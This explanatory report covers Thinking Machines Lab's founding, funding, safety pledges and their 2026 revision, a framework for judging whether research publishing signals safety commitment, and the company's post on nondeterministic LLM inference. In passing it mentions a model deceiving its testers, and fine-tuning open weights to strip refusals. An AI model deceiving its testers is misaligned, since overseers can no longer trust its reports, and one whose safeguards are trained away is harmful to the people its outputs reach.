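# Thinking Machines Lab: Open Research Publishing and Stated Safety Practices

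## The company, its founding pledges and the basic terms

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it on 18 February 2025. The company trains AI models, publishes research on how models work, and sells Tinker, a service that customers use to adapt models to their own purposes. On its launch page, it made three safety commitments: to prevent misuse of its models, to share safety methods with the rest of the industry, and to support outside research on whether AI systems do what people intend.

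### Founders, legal form and money

Murati oversaw the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E before she left OpenAI in September 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025), she started the company with 29 employees, some from OpenAI and others from Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral. Barret Zoph, a former research executive at OpenAI, became chief technology officer, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took charge of research. *Thinking Machines*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, lists six cofounders: Murati, Zoph, Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz.

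The company has been a public benefit corporation from the start, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Reveals Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, which its directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. The form protects directors who give up some profit for the public purpose, but it does much less to make them do so, because outsiders generally cannot sue over the duty. Anthropic, a competitor, has the same form. Control over the company matters more in practice, and Murati holds a deciding vote on the board.

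Investors valued the company at $10 billion before it had a product. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported a first round of close to $2 billion, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other outlets, including The Tribune in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, give a valuation of $12 billion for the same deal because they include the new money. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, joined the round and invested again in March 2026 on undisclosed terms. It also agreed in March to supply chips with at least one gigawatt of computing power from early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

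The company then sought a much larger round, and reports of its size differ. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, cited the same outlet for a figure of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian-language article that cites Business Insider, put the round at $5 billion as of 9 November, led by the venture firm Accel. The deal was close but not closed, and neither Accel nor the company would comment.

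Annual revenue was above $100 million in September, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. A $40 billion valuation is therefore up to 400 times revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect a lot of growth. The company does not charge for its model. It earns money by hosting and adapting models on Tinker, as The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* explains. Growth therefore means more people paying to alter models, and the company has pledged to prevent misuse by these customers.

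| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | Murati launches the company |
| July 2025 | The company announces its first funding round, $2 billion |
| 10 September 2025 | First post on the research blog, Connectionism |
| 1 October 2025 | Tinker opens |
| October 2025 | Cofounder Andrew Tulloch leaves for Meta |
| January 2026 | Cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz leave for OpenAI |
| 10 July 2026 | New mission statement |
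| 15 July 2026 | Inkling, the company's first model for general use; a smaller version follows on 31 July |
| 5 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small, at first only through Tinker; Inkling 2 Mini follows later that month |

### How a language model works, and what it means to release one

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then repeats the calculation with the longer sequence. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference, and chatbots produce all their answers this way.

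The weights are the numbers inside the model that turn the input into those probabilities. Inkling has 975 billion of them, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). At two bytes each, they take up nearly two terabytes, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

Training sets the weights. The developer shows the model a stretch of text and looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The error, or loss, is −log p. It is zero when the model was certain of the right token, about 0.7 when p was one half, and about 4.6 when p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

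w_new = w_old − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where η is the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of tokens (45 trillion for Inkling), this produces a model that has absorbed a large part of what people have written down.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on an existing model. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* distinguishes two ways of doing it. In supervised learning, the customer supplies examples of good answers, and the algorithm lowers the loss on them. In reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no example answers, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The scorer can be a simple check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or another AI model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company used hundreds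 of thousands of long coding tasks for that model, and in many of them an AI grader looked at how the model approached the problem as well as whether the code passed.

This machinery works the same way whatever the customer's purpose. A law firm can use it to teach a model its drafting style, and someone else can use it to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post published after Inkling's release, Thinking Machines Lab concedes that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people have the weights.

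How much that matters depends on the access a developer gives. With inference access, customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the developer can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. With hosted fine-tuning, which Tinker offers, customers can also change the weights, but the altered model can stay on the provider's machines, where the provider can still monitor its use and cut it off. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and retrain them, and the developer cannot take them back. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company proposes a staged release that widens access step by step from inference towards open weights as evidence allows.

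### The pledges, word by word

On its launch page Thinking Machines Lab gave safety one paragraph, under the heading "Learning by doing". The main sentence begins "We plan to contribute to AI safety by" and continues with three numbered items:

1. "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom", as the meaning of "a high safety bar";
2. sharing "best practices and recipes for how to build safe AI systems", which are meant for other companies in the industry;
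3. "accelerating external research on alignment by sharing code, datasets, and model specs".

Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, and a model spec is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave.

The opening words apply to all three items and state only an intention, which the company can change without strictly breaking its word. The word "contribute" doesn't specify an amount. The sentence has no dates, so no pledge can become overdue. It also has no thresholds, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge above which the company would keep a model's weights private, and no means of enforcement, such as an outside auditor or a duty to report.

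In February 2025 the lack of thresholds was unremarkable, because a company with 29 employees and no model had little to apply them to. The gap is harder to excuse from July 2026 on, when the company had put nearly a trillion weights online. The thresholds, too, were still only planned then, about a year and a half after the launch. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that the company has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next or what should stop the process, and says that the company plans to publish a more detailed framework later.

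The first pledge sets two absolute goals, preventing misuse and maximizing freedom, which conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose a user asks a model to find security holes in a piece of software. The user may be a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to break in, and the wording of the request can be identical. Refusing restricts the programmer's freedom, while complying may help the thief. Every developer has to balance the two goals, and the pledge gives no indication of how Thinking Machines Lab would do so. The company's later *Model Acceptable Use Policy* partly clarifies what counts as misuse by banning things like phishing, impersonation and human trafficking.

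The first pledge is also narrower than it looks. It covers "our released models", and the company had no model of its own in general release until Inkling, seventeen months after the launch. Tinker opened in October 2025 with models from other developers. Read literally, the pledge applied to nothing during those seventeen months, though a company that took it seriously would surely have extended it to Tinker. The pledge is also only about what users do. Harm from a model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its testers, falls under the other two pledges or under none.

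The third pledge is the easiest to check, because code, datasets and model specs are either available or not. The second covers recipes for *safe* systems, so a recipe for training a model cheaply would not fulfil it on its own, even if the industry found it useful.

After making the pledges, the company expressed confidence that methods that work on present systems, such as red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave) and monitoring after deployment, should yield lessons for more capable ones. Some researchers would dispute that, since a more capable system might fail in ways that no present system does. A more immediate problem is that a developer can monitor a model only while running it, so it cannot monitor copies of an open-weight release that run elsewhere.

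Higher on the same page, under the heading "Science is better when shared", the company made a separate commitment: "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." The reasons it gave were public benefit and a better internal research culture, not safety. SiliconANGLE conflated the two commitments on the first day, describing safety as one part of a wider open-source programme. The company could publish every week without acting on any of its three safety pledges. Thinking Machines Lab published four posts on *Connectionism* between 10 September and 27 October 2025, covering reproducible inference, the mathematics of training, and cheaper fine-tuning.

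### What changed in July 2026

Thinking Machines Lab had the three pledges on its site in July 2025, and the wording was the same on 7 July 2026. According to Techopedia, the company published a new account of its purpose, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, on 10 July. Its job advertisements in May, reproduced by Jobs Radar, had given the mission as "to empower humanity through advancing collaborative general intelligence". The new mission is "to build AI that extends human will and judgment".

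In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab still commits to publishing, which is now one of its four technical directions. The commitment is written in the present tense and no longer includes the word "frequently". The three safety pledges do not appear. The word "recipes" remains, but in 2025 it referred to recipes for building safe systems, and in 2026 it refers to recipes for helping more people fine-tune models on their own knowledge.

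The company discusses safety mainly in a passage on what it calls "decentralized alignment". It argues that values, like practical knowledge, are spread across many people. A model shaped by one laboratory will carry that laboratory's values to everyone, and whoever takes control of the laboratory will also control those values. The company argues that prompts do not solve this, because they change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If prompts could change those habits, attackers could use them to do so as well. The company concludes that people need to be able to train the weights themselves, making alignment a property of many different models that compete and disagree.

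Much of this is a reasonable case against concentrated power, but aligning a model with its owner does nothing to stop an owner who wants to do harm. The company concedes in one short paragraph that the power to reshape a model can be used for harm. Its answer is research that "enables safer models without taking away ownership". Compared with the first pledge of 2025, the company now puts more emphasis on users' freedom and leaves them some of the responsibility for safety. The Indian Express pointed out when Inkling came out that organisations that fine-tune the model may have to ensure their own version is safe.

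Calling this a withdrawal would overstate the change. A mission essay serves a different purpose from a launch page, and within weeks the company again discussed misuse at length in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, where it described outside testing of Inkling and promised grants for safety research. Still, the company now explains itself mainly in terms of customization and ownership, and its pledges have to be judged by what it does.

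A company with no interest in safety would do many of the same things. It would publish clever engineering posts to attract job applicants and customers, and its lawyers would want an acceptable use policy. It might well give its model away if it made its money on hosting. Stronger evidence would be something such a company has no reason to do, such as turning away a paying customer, holding back a finished model because of a test result, publishing a safety method in enough detail for competitors to copy, or releasing a dataset that lets outsiders find faults in its own models. For each thing Thinking Machines Lab has published, released or funded, the question is therefore whether a company indifferent to these pledges would have done the same.

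## When publishing research counts as evidence of safety commitment

Here, a company is committed to safety if it would give up some profit, speed or good publicity to keep its safety pledges. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from what the company does. An act is evidence of commitment only to the extent that a committed company is more likely to do it than an uncommitted one. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the act should change their estimate.

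The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 80% to odds of 4. Learning of an act changes the odds by one multiplication:

odds after the act = odds before the act × P(act if committed) / P(act if uncommitted)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, both kinds of company are equally likely to act this way, so the action isn't evidence of which kind a company is.

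### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance a company is committed to safety, and the company publishes an engineering post about training models faster. A committed company would publish such a post with probability 0.8 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the odds of commitment rise from 1 to 1.14 and the probability from 50% to about 53%.

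Suppose the company instead publishes an outside tester's results that make its model look bad. A committed company might do this with probability 0.5 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1. That ratio of 5 raises the probability of commitment from 50% to about 83%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end up at about 22% after the engineering post alone, or 56% after the test results alone.

The committed company in this example is less likely to publish the bad results than the engineering post, but the bad results are much better evidence of commitment because an uncommitted company would hardly ever publish them. The argument that a safety-minded company would do something is therefore weak without an estimate of how often other companies do it.

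Engineering posts after the first add very little evidence, because a company that has decided to run a research blog will write them for much the same reasons as the first, whatever it thinks about safety. Four posts, each with a ratio of 1.14, would take the undecided reader to 63% only if each were a separate piece of evidence.

Not publishing bad results is also evidence, and with the same invented numbers it lowers the probability that a company is committed to safety from 50% to about 36%. In practice the drop should usually be smaller, because outsiders often don't know whether a company is withholding bad results or has none.

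Nobody has measured these probabilities, because that would require a large sample of AI companies already sorted into committed and uncommitted. The rule is still useful because people have to state both numbers to apply it, and most disagreements about a company's motives are about the second number.

### Costly signals

An act is strong evidence of commitment when it costs an uncommitted company more than the company gets back. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the logic for hiring, where an employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

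If y* is the threshold of study needed for a degree, a less productive worker gets 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, so studying leaves them worse off when y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − y*/2 by studying, which is more than 1 when y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for instance, studying leaves the less productive worker with 0.5 and the more productive one with 1.25. If the threshold is only 0.5, everybody studies, and the employer learns nothing from a degree.

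So the cost of a signal is informative only if it differs between the two groups. An engineering post may take months of expensive researchers' time, but it would take a company that doesn't care about safety just as long and bring it the same attention. Spence also pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may track one ability and not another. A difficult technical post is good evidence of technical skill, since a weak team could not have written it, but it doesn't follow that the team is careful.

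In Spence's hiring model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs, but people watching an AI company may not learn how committed it is to safety until something goes wrong. On the other hand, Spence's applicants appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, while a company that publishes for years has a reputation it could lose.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define them as statements or actions that bring the sender a political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. They use four types of signal that the political scientist Kai Quek derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking when the loss occurs and whether it depends on what the sender does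 next.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens next | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can earn the cost back by its later actions | Investment in more interpretable models |

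The definition in *Decoding Intentions* fits only some of these types. A sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender keeps its promise. It works as a signal only because a sender with other intentions would not have spent the money.

A safety pledge is a tied-hands signal, and its strength depends on how easily people can show that the company broke it. Thinking Machines Lab's founding pledges have no dates or thresholds, so the company risks little by making them. In Quek's experiments on signals between states, most types of signal improved the sender's credibility only when their cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception and improved credibility even when small. If this holds for companies, a long list of low-cost gestures of the other types should not make a company more credible.

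The timing of a safety commitment also matters. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they describe is that a promise may hold only while there is little to gain from breaking it. An aggressive state could act with restraint until it had the advantage, then go back on its word. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to a company that makes its safety pledges before it has a model to sell.

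Publication worked badly as a signal of safety commitment when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company published a system card, a long document on the model's risks and the testing it had done. *Decoding Intentions* reports that researchers interested in those risks received it well, but that it did less for OpenAI's reputation for safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without comparable published testing. The brief contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot Claude. A company can lose a market by delaying a product, whereas it spends relatively little on writing about risks.

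DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, an article from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners instead. This is stronger evidence of safety commitment than a system card alone, because the company gave up sales. The evidence is still imperfect, because announcing that a model is too capable for general release also advertises it, which gives an uncommitted company some reason to do the same.

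Companies also send signals without meaning to. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* objects to the usual focus on explicit commitments, because every company would like to benefit from making a commitment without having to keep it. It suggests also looking at what organisations reveal in the ordinary course of business. For an AI company, that might include which customers it turns down, how many people work on misuse, and who resigns.

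### Reasons to publish that have nothing to do with safety

AI companies published a lot of research long before anyone treated publishing as a mark of responsibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several private reasons for companies to publish in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Hiring is probably the most important. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the best young ones have the most to gain, so a company that wants them has to let them publish. Bostrom notes that this reason is independent of any altruistic concern.

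A company can also profit from giving an idea away if it sells something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away its programs and charges for consulting and technical support, which it is well placed to provide because it wrote the software. Thinking Machines Lab is in a similar position with Tinker, its fine-tuning service, since research that makes fine-tuning cheaper or easier gives people more reason to use it.

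Companies have other, smaller reasons to publish. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so a company keeps some lead even after it publishes. Doing original research keeps its staff able to understand and use other people's work. Publishing also lets managers compare their team with outside standards, and it brings prestige.

A company with these motives may also care about safety. But the motives give every AI company a reason to publish, which is why the uncommitted company's probability of publishing in the engineering example was as high as 0.7.

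### Whether openness makes AI safer

A company's motives for publishing don't determine the effects, since a post written purely to attract job applicants can still make AI safer and a sincere safety team can publish something harmful. The effects still matter for judging motives, because a company committed to safety will publish more if it thinks openness helps and less if it thinks openness does harm.

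One argument for openness is that it allows outside scrutiny. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about their own system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities. Outsiders can correct this. He adds that outsiders might spend a larger share of their effort on safety than the developer would, since safety benefits everybody and the developer has stronger private reasons to work on performance. He gives an objection to each point. Openness also lets outsiders make a system more capable, so it favours safety only if safety work gains more from outside help than capability work does. And an unusually careful developer might let in people less careful than itself.

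When a company releases its code, others can also repeat the work and build on it. This matters particularly for safety claims, because the evidence that a method reduces harmful answers is stronger once another laboratory has reproduced the inventor's results.

Another consideration is the concentration of power. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls the fear of concentrated power justified and reports that AI safety researchers disagree about how open the field should be. Thinking Machines Lab's mission essay of July 2026 is based on a similar fear.

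Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems is a protection in itself, because they won't necessarily keep each other in check or stay under human control. If they are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw, and open development makes that more likely because everyone can use the same code. This weakens the hope that thousands of people adapting an open-weight model will produce a healthy variety of systems, since their versions may differ in style but share the same underlying flaws.

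The usual argument against openness is that it speeds up AI development for everyone, which leaves less time to make AI safe. Bostrom accepts this but thinks the effect is modest. He adds that people already share safety research fairly freely, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

He worries much more about a close race. If everybody has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be nearly level, and none can stop without falling behind. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six more months. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be first, while a developer with a one-month lead has to choose between safety and winning. Similarly, a developer with a large lead could accept a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while. With many competitors close behind, at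 least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards.

This argument was speculative in 2017, but people inside the leading companies now say something similar. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, and cited competitive pressure as one of their concerns.

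The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in CSET's review of the open-model debate, says that proprietary systems controlling what people read and watch are a bigger near-term threat than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open-source AI. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the opposing worries that malicious users might modify open models to find security holes or get help with chemical and biological weapons, and that foreign adversaries might use the models' weights to catch up.

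Most of this later argument is about weights, which are a much bigger release than a blog post. Bostrom considers different kinds of openness separately. He thinks sharing safety techniques is "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He is less sure about sharing algorithms and code, though he allows that openness now may do little harm if the information would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. A single engineering post from a small laboratory probably has little effect either way.

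Safety methods are therefore the most informative thing for a company to publish. Nearly everyone who cares about safety agrees that sharing them is good, so a committed company has little excuse for withholding them. But a committed company could reasonably publish or withhold research that makes AI more capable. If it took Bostrom's worry about races seriously, its probability of publishing the engineering post might be 0.5 instead of 0.8. That is lower than an uncommitted company's 0.7, so the post would lower the undecided reader's estimate to about 42%.

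### Four tests

It helps to first ask whether a Thinking Machines Lab publication is about safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)*, which scored companies on their promises to the US government, has a usable standard. It credits a company with advancing safety research when the company produces research, or develops research tools, for putting safeguards in place and running safety evaluations. Infrastructure research can qualify if the company designed it for those purposes, but a faster training method does not qualify merely because a safety researcher might one day use it.

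The next test is how much a company with no commitment to safety would have lost by publishing the same research, after subtracting what it would have gained in staff, customers and publicity. Most technical publishing is weak evidence by this test, however much work went into it.

Outsiders also need to be able to check what a company did. A company with no commitment to safety could also announce that it tested its model thoroughly without giving methods or results. A published method that others can run is better evidence, and so is testing by a named outside group that is free to report its findings. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could be dangerous, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes the tension between transparency and security. Voluntary disclosure may also decline. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank,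 expects AI companies' voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive. Disclosures a company makes once it has something to lose are therefore better evidence than those it made at the start.

Finally, it matters whether the company can reverse the act. It can stop updating a blog or rewrite a policy, but it can't recall a dataset that people have already downloaded. Bostrom notes that a company that can stop being open whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing anything. The people in charge may also change. Patell and Guest observe that a signal that would be convincing if a state's intentions never changed can fail because its decision-makers change, and the same is true of a company whose founders leave.

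An irreversible act is good evidence of commitment to safety only if it also passes the first test. For example, releasing weights commits a company to openness because nobody can recall them. But a developer that cared about safety might well prefer, for a while, to keep the option of withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous.

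## The post on why models give different answers to the same prompt

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on 10 September 2025 as the first post on Connectionism, the company's research blog. The post is about nondeterminism, where a language model gives different answers to the same prompt with the same settings.

Some of this variation is intentional, since the program normally picks each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, even when people run a model on their own machines.

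### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. The post's example is a format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format stores it as 1250.

The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

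- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers. All were within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and when two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny error can change which one ranks first.

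Once two answers differ by one word, they diverge quickly, because that word becomes part of the model's next input. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, compared a model's answers when it handled one request at a time with its answers under normal server load. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

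### The explanation the post rejects

Models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once on separate cores. The usual explanation for nondeterminism is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. If the GPU adds each core's result to a running total as it arrives, the order of addition can change from run to run, and so can the rounding error.

Parallel computation on a GPU can make results vary from run to run, but the post shows that this isn't what happens in a language model. When He and colleagues multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit every time, even though the cores were working in parallel.

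The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, rarely add results in the order they arrive. A kernel usually has many separate sums to do, so it can give each core whole sums, and the cores never have to combine results. If it does have to divide one sum, it can still combine the parts in a fixed order. For example, it might divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and always add the five subtotals in the same sequence. Some common versions of the calculations for training do add results in order of arrival, but the calculations that produce an answer normally don't.

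### How other people's requests change an answer

The post's own explanation starts with how servers batch requests. A GPU processes requests much more efficiently in groups than one at a time, so the server runs several through the model together. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, and kernels divide up the work differently for different sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nanjing University, Peking University and Tencent, gives a simple example. A kernel has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request, using two cores. For a single request, it splits the sum to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each core can take whole requests, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Both orders are correct, but they round differently.

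The post demonstrates the effect on a GPU by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The test exaggerates the problem because its numbers run from −1,000 to 1,000 and their products largely cancel, leaving mostly rounding error. Rerunning the test gives the same two results, so the difference comes from the batch size, not chance.

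A server can therefore be deterministic in the narrow sense that exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers, but users control only their own request. The other requests in the batch affect the answer only through how the kernel divides the work, and none of their content leaks into it. According to the post, this also happens on other types of processor.

### Removing the dependence

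A batch-invariant kernel gives the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. Three operations matter for this because they are the ones that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation keeps the numbers that represent each token at a steady scale by dividing them by their root mean square, which requires adding up their squares. In a large batch, each core handles whole tokens, but in a small batch a standard kernel splits the sums to use cores that would otherwise be idle. The batch-invariant version never splits the sums. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those batches run quickly anyway.

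In matrix multiplication, each number in the output is a sum of products. A standard kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. When the output is small, the kernel also splits the sums or switches to hardware instructions that add in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration for every size. In the post's test, it was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

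Attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier text, is harder to make reproducible. For each new token, it computes a weighted sum over all the previous tokens. Servers cache the results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and they process a long prompt all at once or in pieces, depending on load. The order of the sum has to be the same in every case.

Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the cached and new tokens separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second. Handling all 128 together takes four, so the additions are grouped differently. The post's solution is to put the new tokens into the cache before starting the sum, so the layout is always the same.

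Attention sums can also be so long that the kernel has to split them among cores. Standard kernels set the number of parts based on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

### The experiments

Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

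All 1,000 answers were identical with the batch-invariant kernels. This is the best evidence for the post's explanation, since removing the dependence on batch size also removed the variation. The experiment covers only one prompt and one model, but other groups have since repeated the comparison on many more.

To measure how much determinism slowed the model, the team requested 1,000 answers of roughly 100 tokens from a smaller Qwen model running on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. The post says the team had made little effort to optimise the code.

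The last experiment was on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a sampler uses the model to generate attempts at a task, and a trainer then recomputes the probability of each token to adjust the weights. The sampler and trainer are supposed to use the same model, but they usually run on different software and round differently, so the trainer learns from attempts made by a slightly different model.

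There is a standard correction for this, importance weighting, which multiplies each token's influence on training by

probability according to the trainer / probability according to the sampler

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.40, the token counts for 0.8 of its normal weight. Engineers measure the overall mismatch with the KL divergence. This is the average of log(sampler's probability / trainer's probability) over the sampled tokens, and it is zero when the two agree exactly.

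He and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, and KL divergence spiked at around the same time. Training went smoothly both with importance weighting, an existing correction, and when the sampler and trainer matched to the last bit. KL divergence stayed near 0.001 with importance weighting and was exactly zero throughout with exact matching. Both methods prevented the collapse, and the post doesn't claim that exact matching produced a better model.

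### What others built on it

The company released its kernels and an example for vLLM with the post, and promised to add some changes to the attention code later. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode that used the same idea for SGLang, another open-source server program. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode also works above temperature 0, because users can set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Two complete RL training runs produced identical curves.

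vLLM added a mode of its own. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it supports Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips but was still in beta in November 2026, more than a year after the post. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, a paper from Duke University, report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training of DeepSeek-V4.

Later results on RL are mixed, but they suggest that exact matching between training and inference is more useful for preventing a collapse in reward than for producing better models. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, exact matching gave a higher reward over 100 steps when training a small model, but training was 2.4 times slower. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, reduced the extra time to 25% on a much larger model and saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. Jiang also cites a run at the company Fireworks in which the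 reward collapsed around step 20 with mismatched software and stayed stable with exact matching.

Estimates of how much deterministic answers slow a model down vary widely. Some groups reported longer running times and others reported lower throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. The table shows all results converted to running time. The lowest figure comes from *EigenAI* (2026), whose developers measured their own system.

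| Measured by | Test | Running time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the post's kernels, 8-billion-weight model | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 8-billion-weight model, average of two attention kernels | 1.34 times |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 8-billion-weight model, eight workloads | about 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three much larger models | up to about 3.8 times |
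| *EigenAI* | Its developers' own kernels | about 1.02 times |

The post probably understated how much its matrix multiplication kernel slows computation. Gond and colleagues ran the same kernel on an Nvidia H100 GPU and found it 63% slower than Nvidia's library, while the post had reported a slowdown of about 20%. They attribute the slowdown to the ban on splitting sums and the kernel's failure to use recent hardware features, which the post had partly acknowledged.

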